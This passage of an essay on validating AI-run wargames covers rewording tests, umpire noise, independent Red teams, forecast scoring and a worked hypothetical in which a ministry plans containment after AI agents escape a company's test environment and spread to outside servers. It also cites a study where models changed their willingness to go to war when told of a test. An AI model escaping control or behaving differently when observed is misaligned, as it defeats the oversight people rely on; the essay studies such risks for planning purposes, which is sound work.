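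Human players are the most expensive part of any test, so a staff can follow Turn Zero and save them for the decisions that matter most. If the outcome of all 3,000 runs depends on whether a company obeys a government order, the staff can ask ten teams of real executives and lawyers to play that one decision.

### New wordings and repeated rulings

A good test of wording changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language of the prompt. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country called Alpha, whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds of an escalating crisis in advance, and the model chose only the action in the tenth, on a scale from 0 to 10, so no earlier choice by the model could have caused a difference between languages. This design can't measure how small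 differences would build up over ten rounds of real play. The researchers also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because all nine models would then take part. That was sensible for comparing languages, but a staff can't assume that a model would advise a minister in the same way.

A staff comparing two plans should test whether a new wording changes which plan comes out ahead. Someone who doesn't know which plan the sponsor prefers should write the new versions. If the plans finish in the same order under ten rewordings, it is unlikely that more than about a quarter of such rewordings would reverse that order (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). The staff should also vary the doubtful assumptions and check that the rulings change in response.

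Having the umpire rule on the same case repeatedly measures its noise floor, the rate at which its rulings change on a rerun. If a finding rests on 15 rulings that change independently, the chance that at least one changes on a rerun is 91 percent with a noise floor of 15 percent (1 − 0.85¹⁵) and 37 percent with a noise floor of 3 percent. One changed ruling won't always overturn the finding, but a reader who knows the number of rulings and the noise floor can see how vulnerable it is to such changes. Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge publish a short "adjudication statement" on how it ruled, which would include these figures.

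A model that is wrong in the same way under every wording, and on every rerun, passes both tests.

All of these tests are also useful only if the model behaves in them as it will in the game. Chupilkin's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because one sentence about a test changed the models' willingness to go to war. Tests should therefore match the game exactly, including its prompts and length of play, and their instructions should not mention an evaluation.

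### A Red team the designers do not control

An independent Red comes from outside the office that designed the game and gains something from beating the plan. It can be people, a different language model or both. It should be free to try anything the real opponent could physically do, and the staff should record every move the umpire forbids and why.

It is worth checking before play starts that Red can win. A staff could script the best Red move it can think of, feed it to the umpire and see whether Blue's plan ever fails. Epstein suggests a similar check for evaluations, where the designers show before any run that the other path is reachable.

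When Red finds a weakness, people can often check it directly, without relying on the game. Red's failure to find one is weaker evidence that the plan is sound. If a typical team would find a particular flaw 30 percent of the time, five independent teams will all miss it 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), and five copies of the same model will all miss it much more often. An inventive Red also can't show what the real opponent is likely to do.

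### Forecasts and records

If the staff writes down its forecasts before the outcome is known, nobody can adjust them later. The Brier score is a simple way to score them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a game gives an 80 percent chance that a rival will recall its ambassador, the score is 0.04 if the rival does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Saying "50 percent" every time scores 0.25, so if a game's average over many forecasts is higher than that, relying on it is worse than assuming even odds.

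Since events rarely test a game's conditional forecasts, a staff can register smaller forecasts whose outcome it will learn whichever option the leader picks, such as how an ally will vote or how long a repair will take. It will need many of them, because even if a game is perfectly calibrated, anywhere from 13 to 19 of twenty events it rates at 80 percent could easily happen by luck. Good scores on these smaller forecasts are also only indirect evidence of how well the game forecasts a war.

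Registration is useful for the runs as well as the forecasts. If the staff states in advance how many games it will play and how it will count a win, it can't stop at the first result it likes. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a test of cheap AI models on a newly invented strategy game, shows how to handle accidents. One batch of games became invalid because the accounts paying for the models ran out of credit partway through, and the program also mishandled forced moves. The researchers disclosed this, reran the whole batch and reported only the second run. Because the game was new, the models were also less likely to have read how to play it.

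Finally, the decision maker should write down before the game which option they favour and what would change their mind. Afterwards, the staff should record what the decision maker read, what they decided, and whether the game was a reason for the decision. Downes-Martin and colleagues count a game as useful if people act on it in a way that has an observable effect on national security, and note that this usefulness can be negative. Nobody can tell whether it was without such a record, though the record can't show whether the game was accurate. The record also makes decision laundering easier to spot, because a leader who favoured the same option before and after the game can't easily attribute the choice to the game. *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming*, a set of slides for practitioners, states the underlying rule that AI should never make a decision that requires legal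 or moral accountability.

### How much proof for which use

Few games need to pass every test. The amount of evidence should depend on what happens if the game is wrong and nobody notices.

| Use | What the decision maker receives | What the staff should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Raising questions | A list of problems and possible moves | Full logs, and a check of each item by other means |
| Comparing options | An order of preference, with the conditions that would change it | The above, plus varied wordings and assumptions, repeated rulings and an independent Red |
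| Supporting a choice | A claim that an option will probably work | All of the above, plus success on unseen crises, matched human games and scored forecasts |

An AI-run game needs little proof behind it if it is used only to raise questions, because its output isn't treated as evidence. If a model lists fifty ways a plan could fail and forty-five are nonsense, the staff has lost a day or two but found five real problems. The staff still shouldn't assume the list is complete.

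Comparing options requires an intermediate level of evidence. As with the escort formations, the game can rank two options correctly while getting every percentage wrong, but only if its errors affect both. A game that overrates tanks can still compare two tank attacks, but it will mislead a staff choosing between tanks and infantry.

Organizations can slip from one use to another without noticing. The CIA's article on Snow Globe lists repeated automated games "to anticipate possible outcomes and second-order effects" among the system's functions. If officials treat those outcomes as possibilities to consider, the first row of the table applies. If they read the most common outcome as the likely one, the third row applies, even though they have no more evidence than before.

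### A ministry and an escaped AI system

In a hypothetical case, a ministry is planning for the first days after AI agents escape from a company's test environment and spread to outside servers. It could order the company to shut down every copy of its model, isolate the affected data centres in stages, or watch the agents for two days to learn where they are. The ministry runs 1,000 games for each option, with a language model playing the company, the agents and foreign governments, and also umpiring. The agents are under control within a week in 71 percent of the games with a shutdown, 62 percent with staged isolation and 45 percent with watching first. The draft slide for the minister reads "Shutdown works best".

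The staff first reads a random sample of logs. Under the rulebook, a shutdown order takes six hours to carry out, but in about a fifth of the games the umpire made it immediate. The staff moves the delay into ordinary software, which applies it every time, and plays the games again. Shutdown falls to 66 percent. Its lead over staged isolation is now 4 points, about the same as the margin of error for the difference.

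The staff next replays a past crisis, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, using an older model whose training ended before then. In the replays, the company traces the agents within two days, whereas OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in. One incident can't calibrate a game, and the older model isn't quite the one in use, but the mismatch is enough to justify trying tracing times from one day to fourteen. When tracing takes nine days, shutdown succeeds in 41 percent of games and staged isolation in 55 percent. Shutdown does worse because the ministry can't order the right company to shut down until it knows whose agents they are.

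Twelve teams of officials, engineers and company lawyers then play the moment when the order arrives. The lawyers contest the order in five of the twelve games, while the model playing the company had done so in 4 percent of its games. With only twelve games, the true rate for the human teams could be anywhere between about 15 and 72 percent, but even the low end is far above 4 percent.

Across ten rewordings of the scenario, staged isolation ranks first six times and shutdown four times, while watching before acting always ranks last. When the umpire rules again on the same moves, most of the changes depend on whether hidden copies of the agents survive a shutdown. Engineers' estimates of the chance of this range from 5 to 40 percent, so the staff has to vary that figure in the rules too.

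An outside team plays the part of the agents, using a different model and two professional hackers. It soon points out that several hospitals schedule operations with the same company's model, so a full shutdown would stop those operations. The game had measured only whether the agents were under control, not the damage done by the response. Running it more times would never have revealed the hospitals' dependence on the model, which a few phone calls confirm.

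The staff also registers a forecast, with a probability of 85 percent, that the company could stop all copies of its model within six hours of an order. When this is tested in a drill, the company needs nineteen hours. The forecast's Brier score is 0.72, which is poor, but a single forecast is little evidence about the game. The drill result matters more, because the ministry hadn't known how long a shutdown would take.

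The minister had written beforehand that shutdown was the natural choice. After reading the staff's report, the minister chose staged isolation, asked for legal power to enforce orders quickly, and required companies to keep logs that would speed up tracing. According to the record, the minister's reasons were the hospitals, the drill and the lawyers.

The game did not show which of the two leading options contains the agents better, and the report to the minister should say so. It gave a moderately good reason to rank the option of watching first below the others, but the same model umpired every run, so the staff should repeat that comparison with another umpire. The game was mainly useful for raising questions that the ministry could answer elsewhere, whereas the original slide would have used it to support a choice.

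### Cost, precedent and whether validation is possible

The ministry's tests would take weeks and cost far more than the 3,000 games did. Some people will think this defeats the purpose of using AI. *Midway to Milliseconds*, by the American advocacy group ARI, says the Pentagon's wargaming already can't iterate fast enough or scale up, and a long list of tests won't speed it up.

But the quick tests come first. Reading sixty logs, repeating the rulings and trying ten wordings might take two people a few days, and in the ministry's case that alone would have removed the claim on the slide. A staff needs to pay for twelve human teams only if the result survives these tests and somebody still wants to rely on it. Staffs can do much of the work before a crisis, and later staffs can reuse it for the same purpose with the same version of the model. If a staff has two days to decide and nobody has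 done the tests, it can still use the game to raise questions. The objection that testing costs too much is strongest against repeating everything whenever a vendor updates a model, and it isn't clear yet how much of the evidence from one version applies to the next.

Another objection is that it is unfair to demand such tests of AI when human games never passed them. The premise is largely true. League and Dawson say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed didn't adequately measure statistical significance, allow for bias or run enough control games. They argue that AI should be held to the standard of human play rather than perfection, and that seems right. It would be odd to reject a model for being imperfect if its rulings are as steady and well reasoned as those of the officers who would otherwise umpire.

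However, human games have some protection that nobody has to design, such as an officer who objects that a ruling is absurd. AI-run games need explicit checks to replace it. The better response to the precedent set by human games is to apply the easier tests to them as well. Recording what the decision maker thought before a game takes almost no effort, and we would have learned much more about the Sigma games if someone had done it.

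The deepest objection is that nobody can validate a strategic game, because the wars and disasters that matter most are rare or have never happened. This is correct for a claim such as "this plan has a 66 percent chance of working", which no test described here would justify. But the ministry did check some of the game's smaller claims, such as how long a shutdown takes and whether lawyers would resist. Even when nobody can show that a game is valid for a use, a test can show that it isn't, for example if its ranking reverses when the wording changes.

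If a game's forecasts cannot be checked, as this objection holds, that is a reason to keep the game in the first row of the table, where a staff uses only ideas it can check without the game. People more often use the objection to excuse a game from testing and then cite its percentages anyway.
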